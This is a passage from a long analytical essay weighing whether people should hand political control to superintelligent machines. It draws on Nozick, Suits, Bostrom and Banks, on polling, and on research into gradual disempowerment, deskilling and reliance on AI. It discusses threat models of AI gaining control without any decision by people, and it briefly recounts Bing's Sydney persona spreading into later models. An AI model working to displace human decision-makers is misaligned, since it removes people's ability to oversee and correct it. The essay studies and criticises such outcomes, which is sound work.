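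People could keep governing after machines took over nursing, farming and teaching, or keep those jobs while machines set the national budget. If the violin teacher's pupils switch to a machine, she loses much of her purpose whoever is in power. Writers on superintelligence often treat the loss of work and the loss of political control as one, partly because they expect the same machines to cause both. But the fourth claim is about decisions, so a loss counts against handover only if people could have avoided it by staying in charge.

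### Machines that live people's lives for them

In *The Experience Machine*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) poses the best-known test of whether anything matters besides how life feels. He asks readers to imagine floating in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate their brains to give them any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. They would believe it was all really happening. Nozick asks whether they would plug in for life.

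Nozick expects most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and suggests why. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They may also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can build.

Nozick's tank doesn't show that people would lose contact with reality because a kind machine government set their taxes. Under such a government, the violin teacher's sons are still real, and if her novel is good, the achievement is hers. But if Nozick is right, people can lose something important without feeling any worse, so happiness surveys can't settle the fourth claim.

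In the same passage, Nozick imagines a "result machine", which is much closer to handover. For people who want to make a difference in the world, it brings about whatever results they would have produced. Someone who would have spent thirty years founding a hospital gets the hospital at once, and it treats real patients. Nozick finds such machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us". A government that passed exactly the laws its people would have reached after years of argument would be a result machine for a whole country, giving people good laws that they hadn't made.

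Nozick returned to the subject in 1989 with an example of how people might trade happiness for other things. He compared two lives with the same total happiness, one that grows steadily happier and one that grows steadily less happy. Most people would prefer the first, and would give up some happiness to have it. Nozick adds that they might choose differently if the declining life contained vastly more happiness. People could reasonably feel the same about self-government, and accept a somewhat poorer future, but not a ruined one, in order to have made it themselves. Nozick also says he is not asking whether the tank is better than a life of torture. Someone who would refuse the tank could still accept a machine government to escape a nuclear war.

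### Why people refuse to plug in

People often prefer what they already have just because they have it, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, cites experiments in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap it for the other. Only about 10% swapped, although about half would be expected to have received the one they liked less.

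Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, wondered whether the same bias explained why people refuse Nozick's offer. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates with no background in philosophy to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives inside an experience machine and could either stay connected or return to reality.

When De Brigard told participants nothing about their real lives, 54% chose reality. That fell to 13% when he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and was 50% when he said they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. If people cared most about contact with reality, nearly everyone offered the Monaco life would have chosen reality. De Brigard concluded that participants were attached to the lives they knew, real or not, and he still defends that explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter*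 (2025).

These studies were small (the 13% who chose prison were three people out of 24), and De Brigard didn't put Nozick's original question to any of his groups for comparison. Weijers (2013) later asked 79 students that question in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, and about 84% preferred reality. He then tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half far more. About 55% thought Boris should choose the machine.

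But the machine also offered Boris much more pleasure, so his choice wasn't only between reality and illusion. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made the two lives equally enjoyable, and 73 of 81 people said that Boris should choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* considers this study badly flawed because it didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good. That was a mistake, but a less damaging one than it sounds, because Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 thought the choice made no difference.

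Most people in these studies seem to have valued reality, but many would give it up for enough pleasure. People may treat agency the same way. If so, critics of handover have to show that people value governing themselves more than whatever the machine would add, not just that they value it, to defeat the fourth claim.

Status quo bias makes it hard to judge from people's opinions what they would lose under machine rule. Everyone alive has lived under human governments, so some of the resistance to machine rule may be a dislike of change. One way to check is to imagine the opposite change. Suppose a country had lived for three hundred years under a machine that kept the peace, and somebody proposed replacing it with an elected parliament that would probably start one or two wars. Many people who now oppose machine rule might oppose the parliament. Once a machine was in power, the same bias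 would favour keeping it, so people's contentment under its rule would be no better evidence than people's reluctance today.

Not all attachment is a bias, though. Anyone who left De Brigard's machine would lose every friend they had. In a version by Weijers, a man returns to reality and finds his father there, but after a few conversations he realises that this isn't the person he knows as Dad. Someone who goes back into the machine to be with his family may not be making a mistake. Similarly, a people might want to continue the history it has begun, even if a machine could offer it a better one.

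### The Culture and its main characters

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a machine government that many readers would gladly live under. In his novels, superintelligent machines called Minds govern the worlds of the Culture, a civilisation of humans and machines spread across the galaxy (*The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, The New Atlantis). Nobody needs money, and people live in perfect health for about four hundred years. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman have all named Banks as favourite reading, according to *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026).

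In *Consider Phlebas*, the first of the Culture novels, Banks acknowledges that his utopia can meet all its people's desires from its own resources except "the urge not to feel useless". So the Culture sends agents to help less advanced civilisations, whether or not they have asked for it. This work is its only justification for the easy life everyone leads.

In *Amputation of Destiny* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky says he thinks this is not good enough, because the Minds could do the good works better and faster without human help. He also argues that rescuing people can't give life a lasting meaning, because eventually there will be nobody left to rescue.

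Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children supposedly help Aslan defeat the White Witch, but Aslan raises the army and wins the war, and the children make little difference. Yudkowsky's complaint is that the Minds have taken over the role of main character, not that they meddle in people's lives. Even perfectly considerate Minds would have taken over that role. He asks readers whether they would prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds around.

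His essay describes both kinds of loss. When people in the Culture want something, they ask a Mind how to get it, so they rarely achieve anything through their own efforts. A Mind could partly restore this individual agency by telling them to work it out for themselves. People in the Culture also have no shared destiny to shape, and the Minds couldn't give them one without stepping aside.

Yudkowsky would like people to grow gradually more intelligent, eventually become something like Minds themselves, and then decide what sort of galaxy to create. Until then, he doesn't want them to have to live alongside superintelligent beings. One reader objected that somebody would want to become a Mind straight away, and would then overshadow everyone else just as a machine would. Preventing this would require a rather powerful government to limit how fast each person could grow.

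Another reader thought the Culture's humans did need the Minds, because throughout history ambitious people have destroyed societies in search of glory, and something has to stop them. That is probably the best reason to accept a supporting role. Most people would rather be a minor character in a peaceful galaxy than a main character in a war. Yudkowsky deliberately removes this trade-off by offering the same life with or without the Minds. His readers' answers could show that being a main character has some value, but not how much safety or wealth people would give up for it.

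### A life of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought people could still play games when machines did everything else. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but chooses to use a club because otherwise there would be no game.

Suits's hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ants work. The Grasshopper imagines a utopia in which computers supply every material good on request and have already answered every scientific question. Nobody needs work or help. A man who likes carpentry can still build a house by hand, though he could have one instantly. A scientist can still try to prove a theorem without looking up the proof, as people do crosswords without looking up the answers. Suits argues that in both cases work has become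 a game. He concludes that games are what people would do if they had solved all their problems, and so are part of the ideal of human life.

The Grasshopper isn't sure that people could bear a life of games. Towards the end of the book, he imagines them deciding that such a life isn't worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than ones built by computers and that solved problems need solving again, and they eventually outlaw the machines.

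This is a shrewd guess about how people might behave, but games lack real consequences for other people. The carpenter in utopia is as skilled and focused as a carpenter today, but no family will be cold if he builds the roof badly. Some people will hardly miss having others depend on their work. A climber, for example, may care more about a climb's difficulty than its usefulness. A nurse who likes her job because patients need her is less likely to find a hospital game a good substitute.

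John Danaher, the philosopher who warned about algocracy, took Suits's idea further in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argued that people should welcome the end of paid work, because most jobs are bad for the people who do them and are getting worse. But he worried about automation's effects outside work. If machines made all the discoveries and solved all the moral problems, people's actions would no longer have much connection with anything good or true. Machines might also distract people, limit their choices, confuse them about how the world works, and make them passive recipients of benefits.

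Danaher considered two ways out. In what he called the cyborg utopia, people merge with technology to keep up with it. This is close to Yudkowsky's hope that people will grow into Minds. Danaher saw the appeal of people continuing to contribute to knowledge and progress, but he thought this utopia might preserve the competition and drudgery of working life, and that the technology was a long way off. He preferred a virtual utopia, in which people stop trying to solve the world's problems themselves and devote their time to games and other low-stakes activities.

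A chess tournament in a village hall would count as "virtual" in Danaher's sense, which doesn't require a headset. The players would make real friends, learn real skills and show real courage or generosity, so his utopia is very different from Nozick's tank. He also borrowed from Nozick the idea that people could set up many small communities with different ways of life and move between them.

Danaher's virtual utopia is an attractive account of individual agency. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, yet millions of people still play one another. His small communities would also preserve some collective agency, because their members could decide together how to live. But someone has to settle disputes between communities, protect anyone who wants to leave, and decide how much land and energy each community gets. If a machine does all this permanently, people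 will run their own communities but lose control over the decisions that affect all of them. The virtual utopia would make that loss easier to live with without reducing it.

### What is left in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers these questions in an extreme case where people have built superintelligence safely and used it well. In this "solved world", nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, a condition Bostrom calls post-instrumental, and people can reshape human nature.

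According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom calls the loss of jobs shallow redundancy and thinks people could cope with it by developing a culture of leisure, with more time for art, sport, nature and conversation. Deep redundancy would be worse, because people would also lose practical reasons for effort outside work. They would have no need to exercise if tiny robots could train their muscles while they slept, and no need to study French if a machine could write it into their brains.

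In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical necessity to an insect's outer skeleton, which holds its soft parts together. People have to earn the rent and brush their teeth, and these demands give their lives structure. He asks whether people without such demands would become "contented pleasure blobs".

Bostrom responds with what The Independent describes as "five rings of defence" against futility. One is pleasure, which he thinks philosophers dismiss too quickly and which might be the most important. Another is the quality of experience, since people could take pleasure in understanding physics or contemplating great beauty. People could also do things worth doing for their own sake, and create artificial purposes by setting themselves goals with rules, as golfers do.

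The last ring, sociocultural entanglement, is the most promising for anyone who finds games too trivial. Some goals require a particular person's effort because other people care who does the work. Bostrom's interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a wedding speech. A machine might write a funnier one, but the couple wanted their friend to think about them. Similarly, Bostrom says a community has not really kept up a tradition if it sends robots to perform the rituals. He also expects people to notice subtler reasons for acting, such as honouring their ancestors, once more urgent needs no longer distract them.

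How much purpose people would have left depends on how strict they are about what counts as purpose. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander considers increasingly demanding standards. Someone who only wants to avoid artificial bliss can read great books. Someone who wants a chance of failure can climb Everest and ignore the machine that could carry them to the top, just as climbers now ignore helicopters. Someone who insists on making a difference to others is harder to satisfy. One person could arrange to be miserable unless a friend climbed the mountain, which would give the friend a real reason to climb, but Alexander finds this a gimmick.

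Alexander also doubts that sport would survive as well as Bostrom hopes. If a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you would lift in two years, there would be little point in holding the competition. Banning machines from competing wouldn't restore the uncertainty once everyone knew the result.

A larger gap in *Deep Utopia*, for anyone trying to judge the fourth claim, is that it barely considers the loss of collective agency. Bostrom told Greenberg that the book sets aside the problems of governing AI so that it can ask what comes afterwards. People in a solved world might still hold elections, or they might have handed all their collective decisions to machines, and most of the book's sources of purpose would be available either way. The book therefore gives good reasons to think that much of individual purpose would survive a handover.

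Alexander remarks that many philosophers have considered politics the highest human activity, and suggests that it could be a source of meaning even in utopia. For example, people might want zones where no machine will rescue them, so that climbing is still dangerous. They would then have to decide whether a climber who falls into a crevasse and begs for help should get it. This is in tension with Alexander's willingness to let a fully aligned, godlike AI choose humanity's direction. If politics is one of the few serious things left for people to do, a handover would remove it when they most needed it.

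Bostrom also doesn't say how much a gain in one good makes up for a loss in another. Hammerton discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life has to produce something of value. People in a solved world couldn't do that if their efforts were entirely redundant. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, and that in any case such lives would be extraordinarily rich in other ways. Hammerton objects that to know whether this richness would adequately compensate for the loss of meaning, we would need an account of how to weigh one against the other. The fourth claim needs such an account too.

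### The pen and the voice

During the public dispute over handover in late 2026, two essayists described what they would miss. Both were reacting partly to people who seemed not to mind humanity's replacement, such as Musk, who had called humans a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.

Teslo writes for people who want humanity to survive and doesn't try to argue with those who would welcome extinction. She warns her readers that even the futures AI companies hope for may preserve much less of human life than they imagine. She mainly objects to the loss of collective agency, but she also fears that people would stop being useful to one another. Keeping humans in charge would preserve their collective agency but might not keep them useful to one another, since an elected government might automate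 the care of the elderly as readily as a machine would.

Jack Despain Zhou, who writes as Tracing Woodgrains, was about to become a father when he wrote *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026). He objects to "power-seeking men" who would let a machine decide humanity's future, and he states for the record that he does not consent.

Much of the essay is about a more personal loss. Zhou has spent years developing his own voice as a writer, and is proud that Claude Fable 5.2 can often identify him from as few as ten or twelve messages. But he sees Claude's style everywhere, in conference slides, videos and the articles people send him. A friend who had never run *Pokémon Blue* for speed used Claude to optimise a computer-assisted run, and had a world record after a couple of days. Zhou doesn't deny that machines can make art, and he admires some people who make strange new things with them.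 But he fears that millions of people will end up speaking in one voice and think it is their own.

None of this required a handover. People wrote those slides with Claude while living under human governments, and elected politicians could let the habit spread until hardly anyone wrote for themselves. A machine government might discourage the habit. The *Pokémon* record is also a problem for the utopia of games. Players can create a separate category for humans, but none of them can be the first to find a route that a machine has already found.

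Zhou argues against handover itself on the grounds that every person and every group is a coalition of competing wills, so humanity has no single set of wishes for a machine to carry out. Any permanent settlement would leave some people on the losing side for good, and they would be right to reject it. If he is right, people would lose the chance to reopen questions that had gone against them, as well as the satisfaction of taking part. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that a machine might reopen questions more fairly than parliaments do. Perhaps it would, but the losers would then have to persuade the machine rather than other people.

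### What Americans told Blue Rose

In late 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about the futures that AI companies regard as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports the results, which in paraphrase come to this:

| Position | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Are against giving AI legal rights | 72% |
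| Think humans should make every major decision | 68% |
| Have a negative opinion of a future that AI runs | 67% |
| Are against a future in which nobody works | 65% |
| Would not want to live under the rule of a superintelligence | 59% |
| Would press a button to halt AI's progress | 58% |
| Would prefer that no superintelligent agents existed | 45% |

About two-thirds of respondents objected to the loss of work, while 20% welcomed a life without it and 15% were unsure. About two-thirds also wanted humans to keep the major decisions, so the public's worries aren't only about jobs. Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right", not just the risk of disaster.

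Small changes in a question's wording seem to affect the answers. The share of people who wanted humans to make all major decisions was nine percentage points higher than the share who rejected a world run by superintelligent AI, a larger gap than chance would usually produce in a sample of this size. Some respondents may have been willing to live in such a world without preferring it. Blue Rose found that a majority would push a button to stop AI's advance, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found less hostility, reporting that Americans want to slow its development, not stop it.

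People who opposed a world without work may also have had different losses in mind. Some might dread having nothing to do, while others might worry about how they would pay the rent. An earlier Blue Rose survey asked 12,000 Americans about a world where machines did almost all paid work. Ramamurti, in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, concludes from it that people want the gains from AI to be broadly and equally shared. Teslo suspects that people sense they would lose the leverage their labour now gives them, which is a worry about power as much as purpose.

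De Brigard's experiments are a reason not to treat these answers as final. Half his students turned down a life in Monaco, and a world run by machines is much stranger than that. Pollsters could test for status quo bias by asking half their respondents to imagine that machines had always governed well and that someone now proposed putting humans in charge. If most of them wanted to keep the machines, the 68% would reflect people's attachment to the present more than the value of self-government. If most still wanted humans in charge, the case against the fourth claim would be much stronger.

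### People who never steered history

Supporters of handover can reply that hardly anyone would miss influence over collective decisions that they never had. Jane Austen couldn't vote and had no influence over the Napoleonic Wars, but few people would say her life lacked purpose. Most people who have ever lived couldn't choose their rulers, yet they fell in love, brought up children, made furniture, prayed and played cards. Alexander similarly argues that most people today don't meet the stricter standards for purpose in Bostrom's utopia, because they are "just sort of getting by".

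Purpose may matter less than these writers assume. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) complains that Bostrom addresses his question to people much like himself, left-wing academics in rich Western countries, and treats it as a minor detail that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. The review also points out that someone who lived for millions of years would probably change their mind about purpose several times.

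Religious practice is perhaps the safest source of purpose, because no machine can fast for someone on Yom Kippur. Family life is less secure. Bostrom expects some people to find artificial companions more compelling than human ones, and he isn't sure whether the common disgust at this idea is wisdom or prejudice. A child might prefer a patient machine to a tired father, which would be a serious loss for the father. But this could happen in a democracy as easily as under machine rule.

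So most people could probably have good and purposeful lives after a handover. But they would lose collective agency, and that loss would affect some people more than others. Many people find purpose in school boards, trade unions and campaigns to change the law. If a machine made only the largest decisions, school boards could continue their work, but campaigners would have nobody to defeat at an election and no legislators to persuade. People who never campaign also benefit from those who do. If the violin teacher lives in a country with elections, she can vote because other women spent decades campaigning for that right.

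Letting a machine overrule people also benefits them less than it first appears, because they could have much of what a superintelligence offers, including its medicines, forecasts and proposals for peace, while keeping the final say. If a machine prevents a war in which the teacher's sons would have died, she will probably think that a fair exchange for her vote. But the fourth claim should compare what people lose with only the extra benefit of letting the machine overrule them, which might be enormous in an emergency and very small in an ordinary year.

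The teacher may never miss politics. But her younger son might decide at nineteen that his country treats pigs monstrously, and spend his life persuading people to change that. Under a machine government, even if he convinced everyone, the treatment of pigs would change only if the machine decided it should.

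## How control could pass to machines without a decision

A country could come under machine rule without voting on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this might happen through many ordinary choices by companies, officials and customers, none of whom wanted machines to rule. People could steadily lose influence over the country even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked and none seized power or deceived anyone.

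### Why institutions serve people

People influence governments and markets deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence without trying, because governments and companies need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to underrate how much this need protects people, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and for over a century about 60% of national income has gone to workers. A café sells coffee to a bus driver because she has money, and she has money because she is paid to drive a bus. If machines drive the buses, she has less to spend, and the café has less reason to serve what she likes.

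Companies would have reasons to automate even if their owners disliked the result. A firm can copy a machine almost at once, while training a person takes years. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, and the resulting shortage of workers would make firms need the machines more. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines can do every job, so rising pay would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

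Governments depend on people's taxes and obedience. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, quotes the philosopher David Hume's remark that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. Ball fears this may stop being true once a state can raise its revenue from data centres and replace its soldiers, police and clerks with machines. People could then keep voting and still lose their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to "rentier states" that are funded by oil revenue. These states need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

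Culture has also depended on people, because an ideology that ruined its followers usually spread less well afterwards. If machines write, select and pass on most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading however badly its human followers fared. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, defensive personality called Sydney. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts ended up in later models' training data, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar personality in a different company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it may be an early example of a cultural pattern that spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

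Changes in one of these systems can speed up changes in the others. A company that profits from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules and then automate more. Attempts to help may also backfire. If a government pays everyone an income because machines have taken their jobs, the bus driver can still buy her coffee, but she now relies on payments from a government that no longer depends on her taxes.

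People might feel richer throughout. Suppose consumers buy 70% of what an economy produces. If their spending doubles while the economy grows fiftyfold, they will be twice as rich but will buy less than 3% of what it produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

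### A ministry that stops checking

Suppose an education ministry receives 1,000 applications a year for money to repair schools, and buys a machine to help assess them. At first, officials send surveyors to the buildings, form their own view and then consult the machine. They disagree with it about 100 applications a year. Later inspections show that the machine was right in 70 of those cases and the officials in 30.

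The minister tells officials to follow the machine when they disagree with it. This is sensible because it prevents 40 mistakes a year. Before long, officials read the recommendation first and copy it. They have to explain themselves if they overrule the machine and turn out to be wrong, but nobody blames them for following it. Sorota's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes a clerk in this position who rarely overrides the machine, partly because the institution discourages it and partly because the clerk has forgotten how.

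The 30 cases that officials got right were also the ministry's best source of information about the machine's faults. The machine still makes those 30 mistakes a year, but nobody records them. If it misjudged a new building material and its mistakes rose to 150 a year, officials would still record almost no disagreements.

Meanwhile, the ministry stops replacing surveyors who retire. Schools start using machines to write their applications, which grow from ten pages to four hundred because only a machine will read them. Ten years later, the minister still signs every grant, but an official who doubts a decision has no surveyor to send and no time to read the file.

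No one chose to have a ministry that couldn't check its own machine. To avoid it, ministers would have had to keep paying surveyors for work the machine did better, and defend the expense every year.

### How quickly people come to rely on machines

Doctors can lose unaided skill within months of starting to use AI, according to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). Four Polish clinics had introduced AI that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before it arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI.

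A drop of six percentage points is worrying, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study was also observational, so something else may have changed at the clinics, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. Nor does it show that patients did worse overall, since doctors usually have the AI when they need it. The study is relevant to the education ministry mainly because it shows that experienced professionals may quickly lose skill at a task they still perform. The clinics could at least measure the loss, whereas few governments have any record of how well their officials would do without machines.

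In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people override a chatbot's bad advice. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Many could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it gave the right answer. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was right, people who had access to it did about 25 percentage points better than people working alone, and when it was wrong, they did about 15 points worse. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback didn't eliminate the pattern.

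On those figures, the chatbot would raise people's scores if it was right more than 37.5% of the time, assuming they trusted a bad chatbot as much as a good one. So people can gain from relying on a machine even if they are bad at noticing its mistakes, which is why the ministry's policy looked so reasonable. Unlike people doing puzzles alone, however, governments have opposition parties and journalists who benefit from finding errors. That protection weakens if the opposition and journalists consult the same machine.

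The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, 2026), analysed 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It looked for signs that a conversation might distort users' beliefs, lead them to make value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. Some users appeared to send personal messages exactly as Claude had written them. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common over time, and users rated them more highly than other conversations.

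The researchers measured the potential for harm and mostly couldn't see what users did next. One in a thousand is a low rate, but at close to that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have tens of thousands of severe cases daily. The ratings matter more for society as a whole, because if customers like being told what to think, a company that competes for their approval has a reason to keep doing it. Two of the researchers, Douglas and Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, which predicts this sort of pressure.

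People can rely on machines without losing control to them. Most people have become slower at long division since they began using calculators, but they remain in control because plenty of people can still check the answers. No study has yet followed a government department for ten years to see whether anyone in it could still check the work of the machines it relies on.

### Four futures

Bentham's Bulldog divides the far future into four possibilities:

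1. People remain the main decision-makers forever, perhaps with advice from AI.
2. AI takes control but locks in something close to people's present values.
3. AI gains power without anyone trying to give it particular values.
4. AI systems that reflect carefully on morality decide how the future goes.

He prefers the last. The third is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, and Bentham's Bulldog fears it too. He suggests that Duvenaud, who helped describe the drift, may favour some version of the second as one answer to it.

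Bentham's Bulldog thinks humans probably couldn't stay in charge for very long without a great deal of central coordination, because machines would be so much more capable that "selection pressures" would favour giving them the important decisions. If so, people are probably choosing between kinds of handover, and arguments for keeping humans in charge are irrelevant.

Economic competition would put pressure on countries to hand control to machines. If two countries start with economies of the same size, and one lets machines run its economy and grows by 10% a year while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 3%, the first economy will be about twice as large as the second after ten years and 3.7 times as large after twenty. The slower country might then fear for its independence as well as its living standards.

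But people can change the rules they compete under. A nineteenth-century mill owner who refused to employ small children risked losing business to one who did. In 1833 the British Parliament barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, which removed that risk in those mills. Countries find it harder to limit competition with one another because they have no parliament above them. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. Still, a country doesn't have to win every competition to survive, and many small, slow-growing countries have lasted for generations beside much stronger neighbours.

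The argument also depends on the phrase "in the long run." If people had a 2% chance of losing control through competition in each decade, they would have an 82% chance of keeping it for a century but only a 13% chance of keeping it for a thousand years. Now suppose they learn from experience, so that the risk is 18% in the first century and halves in every century after that. They would then have about a 68% chance of never losing control. A small risk makes an outcome inevitable only if it doesn't shrink fast enough, and nobody knows how this one would change.

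The argument also counts against the future that Bentham's Bulldog wants. Machines that stop to consider moral arguments, or give up resources for the sake of wild animals, could lose to machines that don't. If competition is too strong for human government to survive, it may be too strong for reflective machines too, and the third future would follow. If people could coordinate well enough to protect reflective machines from ruthless rivals, they might be able to protect themselves in the same way. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that people would need to coordinate only once, after which superintelligent machines could keep the peace far better than people can. That may be true, but even if machines would be better at holding power, it doesn't follow that people are bound to lose it.

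### "The Silent Consensus"

Many people who build AI seem to accept that competition will lead to machine rule. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) uses the title phrase for the industry's belief that machine rule is inevitable. He published the piece, a version of his Harvard lecture, on OpenAI's website on 18 November 2026, with a note that the views were his own. The Harvard Crimson reported that he said in the lecture that he despised this consensus and rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy".

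Ball's best evidence is that the prediction has been too pessimistic so far. He argued that if someone had described today's AI to believers in the consensus five or ten years ago, they would probably have expected far more unemployment and a much greater loss of human influence than has occurred. This is a fair point against the view that capability leads directly to control. It is weaker evidence about the future, because in the simplified model of wages, workers do well until shortly before they do badly.

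He also said he would change his mind if companies run entirely by AI began to beat companies run by people, in which case "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to go. This test is useful because people could see the result in bankruptcies and market shares, but it wouldn't settle whether voters would let such companies govern them.

The Alexander Hamilton Institute, where Ball is a board member, quotes an earlier essay in which he argued that there is no "we" who decides where technology goes, because "History does not unfold by show of hands." He can consistently urge people to reject an outcome that nobody decides, because millions of separate choices can produce a result that nobody intended. Those choices depend partly on what people expect; for example, a student who thinks machines will do all the surveying won't become a surveyor.

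Believing that an outcome is inevitable can help bring it about. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a solvent bank that fails because its customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, describes something similar among the powerful. AI companies say that only the government can slow them down, the government says that the market will set the pace, and both say that they can't stop because of China. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of promoting inevitability along with the idea that only they can keep people safe. Their motives don't settle whether they are right, but anyone who profits when others believe a forecast should have to offer better evidence than a feeling that it must come true.

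### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out most of what people do when they feel threatened. The paper describes only feedback in which one loss of influence leads to another. Jedlička expects people to organise, governments to take different paths and some trends to reverse. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

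The Netherlands is an example of both the drift toward machine control and the resistance to it. Officials there used automated systems to monitor welfare benefits with little human involvement, and, as Sorota recounts, the state falsely accused more than 20,000 families of fraud. Dutch people saw that something was badly wrong, and the scandal helped bring down the government in 2021, but this came too late for many of the families.

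Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice, and answer that the companies gaining from automation would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. That might weaken resistance, but it seems unlikely to prevent it everywhere, especially when about two-thirds of Americans already say that humans should make all the major decisions. But conflict could also speed up the shift to machines, since a government frightened by riots over lost jobs might automate its police sooner than planned. Jedlička's criticism is therefore a good reason to expect more conflict than the paper describes, but a weaker reason to expect humans to keep control.

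The claim that institutions serve people largely because they need them is also open to doubt. Pensioners mostly don't work or fight, yet politicians in many democracies court them. Norway has enormous oil revenues and remains one of the most democratic countries, probably in part because it was a democracy before it found the oil. These cases suggest that good institutions can outlast some of the pressures that created them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, courts and army, and pensioners' votes count because working people with parents of their own run the elections. No democracy has ever been able to do without people's work, so we don't know what would happen to one that could.

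Some critics doubt that such a state is possible. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that even artificial general intelligence doesn't promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If officials must always supply something that machines can't, people will keep some of their leverage. The fewer officials this takes, the less leverage people would keep, because ten officials are much easier to ignore than ten thousand.

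### When the drift can't be reversed

A drift becomes irreversible when people who want to reverse it can no longer do so, even with all the money and effort they are willing to spend. The education ministry has probably not reached that point after ten years. It could still hire foreign surveyors, limit applications to ten pages and train new staff while the machine carried on working, though this would be slow, expensive and embarrassing.

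Recovery would get harder without anyone noticing a change. Suppose the ministry began with 64 surveyors who were good enough to teach others, and half of those remaining left every five years. It would have 16 after ten years, 4 after twenty and 1 after thirty. No event would mark the year when recovery stopped being realistic. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking human influence with figures such as the share of national income that goes to AI and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. These figures would measure how much influence had shifted to AI, but not whether people could still regain it.

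Losing leverage may be a worse problem than losing skills, because leverage is harder to recover. People have revived lost crafts from books and museum pieces, and a patient AI tutor might train a surveyor faster than a human could. But people used their jobs, their taxes and their army as leverage, so once they lose these, they have little left to bargain with to get them back.

Bentham's Bulldog objects to treating machine rule as uniquely irreversible, because people have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and nobody insists on being certain before leaving power in human hands. He is right that delay has risks, since a human government could, for example, settle on permanently cruel treatment of digital minds. But people who keep power can usually still hand it over next year, when the machines will be at least as capable of governing. People who lose power gradually,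 without deciding to, may not be able to take it back, because they also lose the means of doing so. A strike by the surveyors in the machine's second year would have stopped every school repair in the country, but by the thirtieth year only one surveyor would be left to strike, and the repairs would go on.

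## Arrangements between human rule and machine rule

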